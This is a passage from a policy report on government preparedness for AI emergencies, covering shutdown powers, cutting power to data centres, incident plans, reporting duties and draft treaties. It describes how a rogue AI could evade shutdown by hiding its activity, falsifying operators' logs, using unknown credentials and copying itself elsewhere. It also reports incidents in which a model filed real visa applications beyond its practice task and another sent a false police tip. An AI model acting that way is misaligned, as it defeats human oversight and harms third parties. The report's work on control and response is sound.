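Every year, officials would revise the definitions of the companies and models covered, but they could not change the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to get that definition right at the outset. The exclusion for testing could end as soon as a system reaches a computer outside the test, and another clause could let officials act on strong evidence of imminent harm.

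California has not yet defined what would trigger a shutdown. Bureau of AI criticises the SAFE AI Act for the same omission. The Act, a federal proposal that three members of Congress outlined on 19 November, would allow officials to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI advises companies to base their own triggers on observable events, such as a model acting outside its test environment. This advice also suits legislators, because officials can check an event in the logs more quickly than they can agree on how dangerous a model is.

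### Why the British government said no

In September 2025, before these incidents, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, reported that the British government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relied too much on voluntary promises from AI companies. The centre wanted ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to models during a crisis. It also called for regular exercises with the leading companies. Gevao summarises the report for the law firm Burges Salmon in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

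Britain has no legal power designed for shutting down an AI system in an emergency, though ministers could try the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which allows them to requisition property. They did not use the Act's emergency powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so relying on them in an AI incident would mean testing an unfamiliar law and an unfamiliar technical procedure at the same time.

Eleven MPs and the campaign group ControlAI supported Sobel's amendment. In September 2026 the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling BBC News that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" because people could still develop or misuse the same models elsewhere. In the BBC's report, reproduced in Slashdot's *UK Government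 Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo agrees that a national switch would not protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in America.

This is a good argument against relying on the switch when the model runs abroad, but it is much weaker when the machines are in Britain. If an AI agent were attacking hospitals from a data centre in Slough, British officials would be best placed to stop it, and the fact that the same model also runs in Virginia would be no reason to leave the agent running. Sobel's amendment covers data centres as well as access to models, but the Cabinet Office's reply deals only with access.

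The government has instead sought information. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a new government clause from about the same time as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Inspection may give ministers earlier warning, but they would still need a way to act on it.

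The bill was in its closing stages by late November. Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026) records that the House of Commons voted on one of the Lords' amendments on 24 November. In September, the BBC had judged that a shutdown power was unlikely to become law because the government opposed it.

### Cutting off the electricity

Suppose that the company cannot or will not stop its system. Many people assume that the government could then cut the power. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a white paper from Brown University, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough. They treat it as the last of six increasingly drastic responses:

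| Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Developer or business using the model | The system hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| Shut down the facility | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or does not respond |
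| Force network companies to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges | They miss one connection |
| Cut the grid supply | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system moves abroad |

These failures may well occur together, because a capable system could cause several of them itself by deceiving its operators or falsifying their monitoring.

Colgan and colleagues give the example of a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. It sends the firm false logs, and the model's original developer has no control over it.

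The US bill would be little help here because it covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost over $100 million in computing to develop. The mid-sized firm probably earns too little, and the original developer has nothing to switch off. Under the British amendment, officials could go directly to the data centre.

Officials would first have to find where the system is running. Colgan and colleagues list not knowing this as one of five ways an order to cut the power could fail. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so there are many more places to look. On the earlier estimate that a trillion-parameter model fits on 13 Nvidia H100 chips, one copy would draw about nine kilowatts. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the load of a 100-megawatt data centre, too little to notice on an electricity meter. Cutting power to the whole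 building would also stop thousands of unrelated computing jobs.

On-site backup power is another reason a shutdown could fail, and Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which data centres kept running after losing the grid. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* reports that data centres ran on backup power for several days after a 2025 substation fire in Loudoun County, Virginia. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports a count of 12 projects, with 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, that would run mainly on their own power. One small off-grid data centre in Virginia lost its gas turbines for 24 hours in July and switched to diesel generators.

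The white paper's other main concern is legal and institutional uncertainty. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules for the grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer because its computers are harming people far away. The federal government has emergency powers over electricity, but it has generally used them to let power plants run harder in extreme weather. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that new orders also let grid operators tell data centres to use their own generators during heat waves. These orders take data centres off the grid but leave their computers running.

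Colgan and colleagues consider a court order the realistic way to disconnect a system if companies do not act voluntarily. But the system might copy itself elsewhere before a judge ruled. They accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work against a system that can move faster than officials can find it, and that officials might quickly set legal obstacles aside if civilisation were threatened. Their argument therefore concerns moderately dangerous systems running on machines that officials can identify.

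For those cases, it would be better to prepare an order to the data centre operator than one to the electricity company. The operator can switch off particular servers without cutting off other customers, even if the site has backup generators. It would need to know which servers a customer is using and have staff who can reach those servers at any hour.

Colgan and colleagues also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This criticism is only partly fair to the US bill, which requires developers to be able to stop their own models but provides no way to stop copies on other people's machines. The British amendment comes closest to meeting the criticism, since it requires equipment and exercises at the data centres.

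### The cost of stopping and the risk of misuse

A shutdown also harms people who depend on the system for legitimate work. Some invented numbers show how this affects the decision. Suppose that stopping a popular model costs its customers $100 million a day and that the order lasts a week, about as long as the US bill allows for a request and a reply. The total is $700 million. If a rogue system would otherwise cause $10 billion of damage, the order is worthwhile when the chance that the system really is rogue exceeds

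$700 million ÷ $10 billion = 7%.

Moving customers to an earlier version of the model might cost a tenth as much. If that stopped the danger equally well, officials could justify it at a probability of 0.7%. Milder measures therefore let officials act sooner and on weaker evidence. The US bill tells Homeland Security to consider requiring companies to prepare several such measures, including slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities, and switching to a backup or an earlier version.

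Estimating the effects of a shutdown during an emergency is hard unless somebody has already worked out which services depend on the model. A-Team Insight warns that without this information, authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling services unrelated to the incident. The US bill requires Homeland Security to take account of disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules, but hospitals and banks would still need to find out for themselves what happens when their AI supplier goes offline.

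An administration in a dispute with an AI company, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic, could also abuse the power by using the clause on unintended goals as a pretext. The US bill has weaker protection against this than the ARI blueprint, whose emergency orders lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. Orders under the US bill do not expire, and a request for reconsideration fails if the Secretary does not answer it in time. The bill requires a report to Congress on each order, but Congress could not reverse a bad order quickly. Automatic expiry would be a better safeguard, and it would not delay the initial shutdown.

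Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that a mandatory switch would bring about the disaster it is meant to prevent. This could happen if an attacker gained control of the switch and used it to disable AI systems that hospitals or power companies rely on. Under the US bill, the company carries out the shutdown order, so the government has no remote control. Companies could reduce the remaining risk by requiring two people to approve any complete shutdown.

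That safeguard conflicts with the need for speed. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" because powerful AI systems run across many machines and can't be stopped by unplugging one of them. An automatic system can act long before an official has read the first report. It seems sensible to let it pause a few agents by itself but require human approval to stop a service that millions of people use. A government order would then matter mainly when the company disagreed about the danger or had lost control of the system.

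### Whether an unused power is ready

None of the three proposals is shelf-ready, because none is law. Even if one passed, it would still need to be tested. The US bill requires developers to maintain the ability to shut down their models but does not explicitly require them to practise doing so. Homeland Security could require drills when it writes the detailed rules. Without drills, the shutdown process might not be tested until the first real order.

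The June action against Anthropic is the closest thing to a live test so far. It showed that a cooperative developer can withdraw a model from all its customers, but it provided no evidence about a developer that refuses, a copy on rented servers, or a data centre that has to identify one customer's machines at night.

The legal authority should last longest. A statute can remain usable for many years unless a court strikes it down or the legislature repeals it, though its figures become outdated sooner. The US bill covers systems whose development took more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices, or about 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations at the price assumed earlier. If computing became half as expensive, that threshold would double to about 5.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and some existing models would no longer be covered. The yearly revision could correct this.

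A list of sites goes out of date within months as companies open data centres and move models between them, and it could never include every rented server that might run a copy. The government should limit the list to the main developers, cloud companies and large data centres, and check it every quarter. For everything else, officials would need a quick way to ask cloud companies who is using which machines.

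The technical procedure can fail after any major software change. Developers could test it with each model release by moving a small share of users to the previous version and confirming that the new one has stopped. Data centre operators could rehearse on a few servers running harmless software. If four engineers at a company each spent one week a quarter on these drills, the drills would cost $80,000 a year, at the $5,000 per engineer per week assumed earlier.

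## Standing plans and contacts for AI incidents

An official with the power to stop an AI system still has to hear that something is wrong, judge how serious it is and reach the people who can act. A standing incident plan settles as much of this as possible beforehand. It requires little besides staff time, but it can go out of date without anyone noticing.

### What a plan contains

Most plans sort incidents into severity levels and give each level a trigger, so that staff don't have to debate during an incident whether to alert the minister. A plan names the agency or person in charge, lists contacts at developers and suppliers, and sets out who must receive a report and by when. It also covers how to contain the problem, who speaks to the public and how often everyone rehearses.

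Virginia ODGA's *AI Incident Response Playbook Template*, from the state's data governance office, is a plain example that any Virginia agency can fill in:

| Deadline | Steps |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | Tell the system's owner, stop the system if it is harming people, preserve the evidence, choose a severity level |
| 4 hours | Gather the response team, work out who is affected, contain the problem |
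| 24–48 hours | Notify the people affected and the relevant state offices |
| 5 business days | Find the root cause |
| 10 business days | Correct records, reverse bad decisions, retrain or disable the model |
| 20 business days | Review the response |

The containment steps include cancelling credentials, restoring an earlier version of the model that the agency has already checked, and removing bad data from the documents the model searches.

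The template has three severity levels, and one of its examples shows how hard they are to apply. An incident is Level 1, the most serious, if an AI system makes significantly inaccurate decisions about people's benefits. It is Level 2 if staff catch the error before it affects a decision. In the example, fraud-detection software wrongly flags 50 benefit applications and delays them, which seems to fit Level 1, but the template classes it as Level 2. Only Level 1 requires the system's owner to call the lawyers and the security officer at once. An hour-long exercise would probably reveal this inconsistency.

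### Where ordinary cyber plans fall short

Hengesbaugh (2026) writes in *Preparing for AI incidents* that many organisations have a plan for cyberattacks but few have adapted it to AI. Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident-response team at Amazon Web Services, makes the same point in a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026). Saul thinks every phase of the usual response needs rethinking when the target is a model or an autonomous agent.

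*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) separates attacks on AI systems from incidents in which the use or malfunction of an AI system causes the harm. Attacks are easier to plan for because a cyber plan still roughly fits, as when a thief steals a model's weights. It fits less well when a model invents facts or finds a loophole in its instructions, because there is no intruder to expel.

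*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites an analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. A plan that covered only attacks would have missed nearly all of these cases. The share may be lower now, since the sample predates today's AI agents and attackers don't usually publicise their work.

Investigators may also need weeks to find the root cause, so Virginia's limit of five business days looks optimistic. An agency that adopts the template should decide how it would manage for a month. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a "Short-Term Containment Plan" before deployment, setting out what to do with the system during an investigation. The owner might leave it running under closer watch, limit it to low-stakes tasks, go back to an earlier version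 or do the work by hand.

The organisation that suffers the harm often cannot repair the model. Suppose a hospital buys appointment software from a vendor, which built it on a frontier developer's model, and patients start missing appointments. The vendor can change the software, but only the developer can change the model or find out whether other customers have the same fault. Under Virginia's template, the agency contacts the vendor, and later reviews the contract and requires a corrective action plan. The contract could prepare for this by requiring a staffed emergency line, access to logs within hours, and an earlier version of the model that stays available.

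Contracts do not help outsiders such as Hugging Face, which had no part in the test that led to the July 2026 intrusion. To help such organisations, the main developers could publish emergency contacts and agree to exchange technical traces when first contacted.

### The American plans

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) contains one of the earlier detailed proposals for a federal system. It examines three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system that escapes control after speeding up its own development, a foreign theft of model weights, and users who get past a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first, some of the developer's employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell.

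Their recommendations are meant to address gaps like that one. They wanted a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular government interviews with developers' employees, and auditors inside the companies. A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. The government would also write plans for particular scenarios, specify what would trigger each plan, and hold regular drills. Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that imagined scenarios are not evidence of how likely these emergencies are. But a hotline and a clear division of duties between agencies would be useful in almost any emergency, and neither costs much.

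The AI Action Plan of July 2025 adopted a narrower version. In the text reproduced by AGORA, the incident-response section directs NIST to work with industry to account for AI in response teams' standards and equipment, including the "fly-away kits" that teams carry to the site of an incident. It also tells the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to revise its response playbooks so that agencies' security chiefs consult their AI chiefs and CAISI, the government's model-testing office. A separate section orders the creation of an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which operators of power grids, banks and other critical infrastructure could warn each other about threats. Neither section sets a deadline.

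Progress has been slow. NIST held its workshop on the subject in May 2026, ten months after the plan. Raunak and Cihon announced two lines of work there, one to update existing cyber guidance for attacks on AI and another to write recommendations for misuse and malfunction. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announced a report on the discussions among more than 400 participants. It still lists the update of NIST's main incident-response guide as future work.

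*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, is more concrete. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents with little supervision.

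The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the guidance covers incidents that harm nobody outside the company, and it has a separate category for near-misses. Developers should keep logs that are hard to tamper with, reconstruct what the agent did, and strengthen their controls before restarting it.

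Hoefer's main example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode in October. The White House's AI task force then announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process.

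The federal arrangements are therefore a mixture of working documents, unfinished orders and proposals:

| Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|
| General guide to cyber incident response | In use since 2025; update for AI planned |
| CISA playbook for sharing information about AI cyber incidents | Published January 2025; voluntary |
| Practices for incidents during training and testing | Published October 2026; voluntary |
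| Process for developers to report incidents to the White House task force | In design since October 2026 |
| AI-specific changes to CISA's response playbooks | Ordered July 2025; still to be done in November 2025 |
| AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center | Ordered July 2025; not yet operating in November 2025 |
| Emergency unit, expert hotline and regular national drills | Proposed by Wasil and colleagues in 2024 |

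The November 2025 entries come from *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) that has a chapter on incident response. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, adds that no federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

CISA can act quickly by issuing an emergency directive to federal civilian agencies. In 2024 it used one to make them disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product within two days, CNAS reports. It could presumably order them to remove a compromised AI tool in the same way. But a directive requires an information security threat, so a model that merely gives wrong answers might not qualify. Directives also don't cover military systems or most private companies. For expert help, IAPS's *Building AI Surge Capacity* recommends a reserve corps whose members already have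 security clearances, and contracts that agencies can activate immediately.

### Loss of control, and China's approach

The hardest incident to plan for is one in which an AI system resists the response. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) examined this for the research organisation RAND in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*. They found no agreement on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Developers' published safety frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation, and nobody had set a clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency.

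Somani and colleagues therefore want governments to agree on a definition and criteria for detection, and to consider compulsory reporting. Developers would write and practise escalation procedures and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Firewalls and malware detection would still be necessary, but could fail if the system already controlled substantial resources.

These recommendations do not specify the containment measures. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes different measures for accidents and for adversarial systems. Automatic circuit-breakers, like trading halts on a stock exchange, suit accidents. If trading agents were driving each other into ever faster transactions, for example, breaking the connection between them should end the accident. An adversarial system would adapt to the response, so officials would need a planned series of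 stronger measures. They would also have to remove the system before lifting the containment, or the danger would return.

The circuit-breakers are worth building now, partly because they work before anyone knows the cause of an incident. The measures at the top of Gruetzemacher's scale are much harder to prepare. They include shutting down power and production and accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. No drill could test them realistically, and officials seem unlikely to authorise them while experts disagree about the warning signs.

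China has gone further in including AI in its ordinary emergency system, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, published a draft response guide for generative AI services in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025.

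The guide has ten categories of incident and four severity levels. It follows the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Companies should monitor their models' inputs and outputs automatically, act on emergencies quickly and assess their own performance afterwards.

This supplies some of what Somani and colleagues found missing, particularly common severity levels, but it is weaker on catastrophes. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and security, and that measures to reduce catastrophic risk during development are still immature. They therefore propose that regulators require "frontier safety policies", in which developers commit in advance to testing their models for dangerous capabilities and to applying specific safeguards if a model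 crosses a threshold.

Thresholds like these would make good triggers, but the proposal mainly serves the first two phases. Zhang and colleagues compare it to fire-resistant building codes and say they are less interested in fire escapes. A government preparing for an incident needs both, and having a severity scale does not mean that a provincial official would know which developer to call at night.

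### Europe's contracted responders

The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created a Cybersecurity Reserve of private incident-response companies that the EU vets and contracts in advance. Member states, EU institutions and some partner countries can call on these companies during a serious cyber incident, and should receive an answer within 48 hours. Moldova became one of those partner countries in 2025.

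ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reserve with €36 million over three years, or €12 million a year. Assuming a contracted specialist costs €10,000 a week, the annual budget buys 1,200 weeks of work, equivalent to about 23 people working full-time. This could help with a few national incidents at once but would leave little for each country if an AI-driven attack struck all 27.

If nobody needs the responders, the contracts let users spend the time they have paid for on preparation, such as testing a hospital's defences. Other reserves could copy this feature. It gives the government something for its money in a quiet year, which also makes the budget easier to justify.

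No request for the reserve's help with an AI incident has become public. The contractors could clean up a network after an AI-enabled attack much as they would after any other. They could do less about a faulty model, because they have no access to its weights or its developer's logs. The EU could partly solve this problem by adding the main AI developers' emergency contacts to the reserve's procedures and rehearsing a joint response.

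### Duties to report an incident

Governments have moved faster on reporting than on response. The deadlines depend on the place and the type of harm:

| Rule | Shortest deadline | Other deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days for other critical safety incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, for safety incidents | None | Takes effect in January 2027 |
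| EU Code of Practice | 2 days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches; longer for other harms | Voluntary, but one way to meet binding duties under the AI Act |

These deadlines generally start when the developer learns of the incident, so they do not cover the time before detection. In July 2026 another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Better monitoring could have cut two months from the delay, compared with about two weeks at most for a 24-hour deadline.

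The false tip and the visa applications probably both fall outside California's law, whose definition of a critical safety incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risk. But a planner would want to study both episodes as warnings. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, recommends covering near-misses for this reason.

Companies under a wider duty to report may be less candid. As Hoefer points out, a frank account of what failed, and when engineers knew, is useful to prosecutors as well as to people trying to prevent a repeat. The EU Code deals with this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. In the United States, companies that share cyber threat information rely on a 2015 law to keep it out of lawsuits and public records. That law lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress later revived it only temporarily.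 A company's lawyers will be slow to approve a frank report if they cannot be sure the protection will last.

Congress is considering several reporting proposals. A House bill introduced in June would require frontier AI developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). Another proposal would combine incident reporting with transparency rules and outside audits, according to Saxena. In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

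Someone also has to collect the reports. In December 2025 there was still no central federal database of AI incidents, although aviation and medical devices have long had their own systems (Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025)). *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine safety-critical industries to set out the design choices, including who must report, whether they can stay anonymous, and what the recipient does next.

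Critics focus on that last choice. The Future Society objects that "reporting is not response", and the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, agrees. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns governments not to assume that a reporting duty can substitute for the ability to respond. It also warns against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis. Longer deadlines would suit the Forum's members, but the warning is reasonable. A short first notice followed by a fuller report would allow both prompt reporting and thorough analysis.

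The criticism is correct, but it doesn't justify dropping the reporting duty. In California, reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which already coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes. SB 53 doesn't give that office the power to order a developer to stop a model. But staff who learn of a danger within 24 hours can still warn hospitals and utilities, provided that someone reads incoming reports, including at weekends, and has the phone numbers of those hospitals and utilities.

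### What exercises and investigations have shown

CISA's partnership with industry, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, held two discussion exercises on AI incidents in 2024. CNAS reports that the first, in June, brought together the FBI, the NSA, companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, and observers from four allied countries. The partnership used the lessons from both exercises to write the information-sharing playbook that CISA published in January 2025.

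The exercises produced a usable document within seven months of the first session. CNAS gives no measure of how well the participants performed, such as how long they took to agree who was in charge. The playbook deals with voluntary information sharing, which is only one part of a response. Its definition of an AI cybersecurity incident covers threats to the security of AI systems, so a model that malfunctions without an attacker would fall outside it.

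The leading AI companies also rehearse for incidents, but partly to prepare for the political response. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. They focus mainly on educating members of Congress, so that the companies can influence the laws that follow. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios without treating any as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Political preparation is understandable, but it will not restore essential services. An exercise that included a utility and a hospital would be more useful to the public.

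Smaller exercises can still find faults. In-Q-Tel runs a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector while officials are using it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. Participants have to decide whether to keep relying on the tool, a decision that a containment plan should already cover.

Investigations of real incidents give the best evidence on how long it takes to find a cause. In May 2023, hackers backed by the Chinese state broke into Microsoft's cloud and read US government emails. That September, Microsoft published an incorrect explanation. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company experts, released its findings in April 2024, almost a year after the breach, and blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft. This was an ordinary cyberattack on one of the world's most capable technology companies, so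 a few weeks may not be enough to find the cause of a complicated AI incident.

The board's members served part-time and could not compel companies to give evidence. They completed only three major investigations before the Trump administration dismissed them in early 2025. CNAS proposes an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and the power to demand documents in return for some protection from lawsuits. Such a board is a good candidate for preparation because a government can write its rules and choose its members before there is anything to investigate.

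### What lasts and what expires

Names are the first thing to go out of date. Suppose that a response needs ten particular people and that 20% of them change jobs each year. The chance that all ten are still in post after *t* years is

0.8^(10t).

The chance is 57% after three months and only 11% after a year. If each person has a deputy, and the response fails only when both members of a pair have left, the chance after a year rises to 66%. With deputies and a check every three months, it stays at 97% or above. A duty desk with a permanent telephone number is more reliable still, because the number belongs to the role and the employer has to keep somebody answering it.

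Lists of models and technical steps go out of date with each major model release. An instruction to return to the previous version of a model is useless if the developer has withdrawn that version, and a list of credentials to cancel is incomplete as soon as an engineer connects the model to another system. Whoever releases the new model should update these lists at the same time.

Roles, legal authority and rules for preserving evidence can last for years. Secure channels also last if somebody renews the accounts and keys and tests the channels occasionally. These channels need to be separate from the organisation's normal email, which an intruder may be reading.

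Official plans and guides change much more slowly than the technology. NIST published the last two versions of its incident-response guide in 2012 and 2025, according to the timeline in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026). The US national plan for cyber incidents dates from 2016, and CISA did not publish a draft update until December 2024. TC260 took nine months to turn its draft into a final guide. Such delays are tolerable for a document that describes roles and phases, but telephone numbers and model names need updating more often, so they belong in a separate annex that staff can revise on their own.

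In-Q-Tel's list of nine topics for an incident-response policy includes who will revise the policy, which is easy to leave out. Revising and rehearsing a plan is cheap. If eight people each spend one day a quarter checking the contacts and technical steps, and 20 people each spend one day a year on an exercise, the total is 52 working days a year, or $52,000 at the $5,000 a week assumed earlier for engineers.

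## Draft international agreements and the tools to verify them

A national incident plan does not bind other countries, and the most capable AI systems come from two rival countries. Governments could draft an international agreement before they are ready to sign it, and build the tools to check that the other side complies.

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by Chatham House, a policy institute in London, makes the case for drafting agreements early. It argues that binding limits on frontier AI are close to impossible at present, because the United States can regulate its own companies and so has no incentive to constrain them by treaty, while China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training methods. A crisis could briefly make inaction worse than agreement, before attention moves on and opponents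 regroup. Countries with texts and institutions ready when the crisis came would shape the new rules, and the rest would have to accept them.

The two countries have since agreed on more than this argument might suggest, without a catastrophe happening first. In September they decided to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) adds that they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But the deadlock over binding limits remains, as nothing made public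 limits what either country may build. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) also notes that neither side has explained how the military principle will work.

### Texts that governments could keep ready

Wilkinson and colleagues use the term "off-the-shelf" agreement for a text that states have negotiated but not adopted, and they set three conditions for it. States must already have settled its scope, its main duties and wording, and its general approach to enforcement. It must consist of modules, so that negotiators can pick the parts that fit the crisis and amend them later. Existing bodies must be ready to monitor it. After an AI-driven attack on banks, for example, governments might adopt the modules on incident reporting and financial infrastructure and leave out those on weapons.

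States would agree in advance on red lines for unacceptable AI risks, and crossing one would trigger a specific protocol, such as sharing threat reports when somebody uses AI to design a biological weapon. Some protocols would not require a treaty. For example, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI.

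The first condition is hard to meet, because states that could agree on duties and enforcement today would hardly be deadlocked. Wilkinson and colleagues answer that governments can discuss a text more freely when nobody is asking them to sign it, and can leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until later. That makes a draft possible, but governments would then have to negotiate those questions during the crisis.

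One precedent for drafting an agreement in advance is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it. This shows that a draft can remain useful for years, but no crisis prompted the amendment's adoption. The amendment also built on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that nearly every country had already joined, and AI has no equivalent treaty.

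Chernobyl is a better precedent for drafting agreements in advance. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and five months later states adopted two conventions, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on providing assistance after an accident. The drafters could start from guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1984 and 1985. Neither convention limits what a country may build, so the closest AI equivalent would be a treaty on reporting incidents.

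### What three earlier crises changed

Wilkinson and colleagues test their argument on three crises. One is WannaCry, malicious software that infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million.

| Crisis | What existed before | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum | The stronger Financial Stability Board succeeded the Forum; Basel III set new capital rules for banks; the largest banks now face automatic extra supervision |
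| WannaCry, 2017 | A new British cyber agency, UN norms from 2015 and a software patch that many organisations had not installed | Britain centralised its response to cyberattacks; states later reaffirmed the UN norms |
| COVID-19 | The World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Health Regulations | A Pandemic Agreement whose key commitments are missing or non-binding |

The financial crisis fits the argument best. Every major economy suffered at once, experts understood how the failures spread, and officials had institutions they could act through. But regulators wrote Basel III after the crisis, and it took them about two years. The case therefore supports having institutions ready more than having draft agreements ready.

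WannaCry is weak evidence about treaties. A researcher stopped the attack on its first day by registering a web address, and the UN norms had already existed for two years. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves say that the attack changed little internationally, because no institution had the authority to act or a prepared procedure.

COVID-19 showed that a global crisis does not always lead governments to cooperate. The International Health Regulations already bound 196 countries to report dangerous outbreaks, yet governments acted separately, disputed the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. Wilkinson and colleagues blame WHO's lack of enforcement power and the lack of a shared understanding of the threat. They conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if it harms all the major powers equally, has an undeniable cause, and falls in a field with trusted experts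 and working institutions. An AI crisis could easily fail the first two conditions, since a model built in one country may do most of its damage in another and investigators may need months to identify the cause.

### Why a text needs a way to check it

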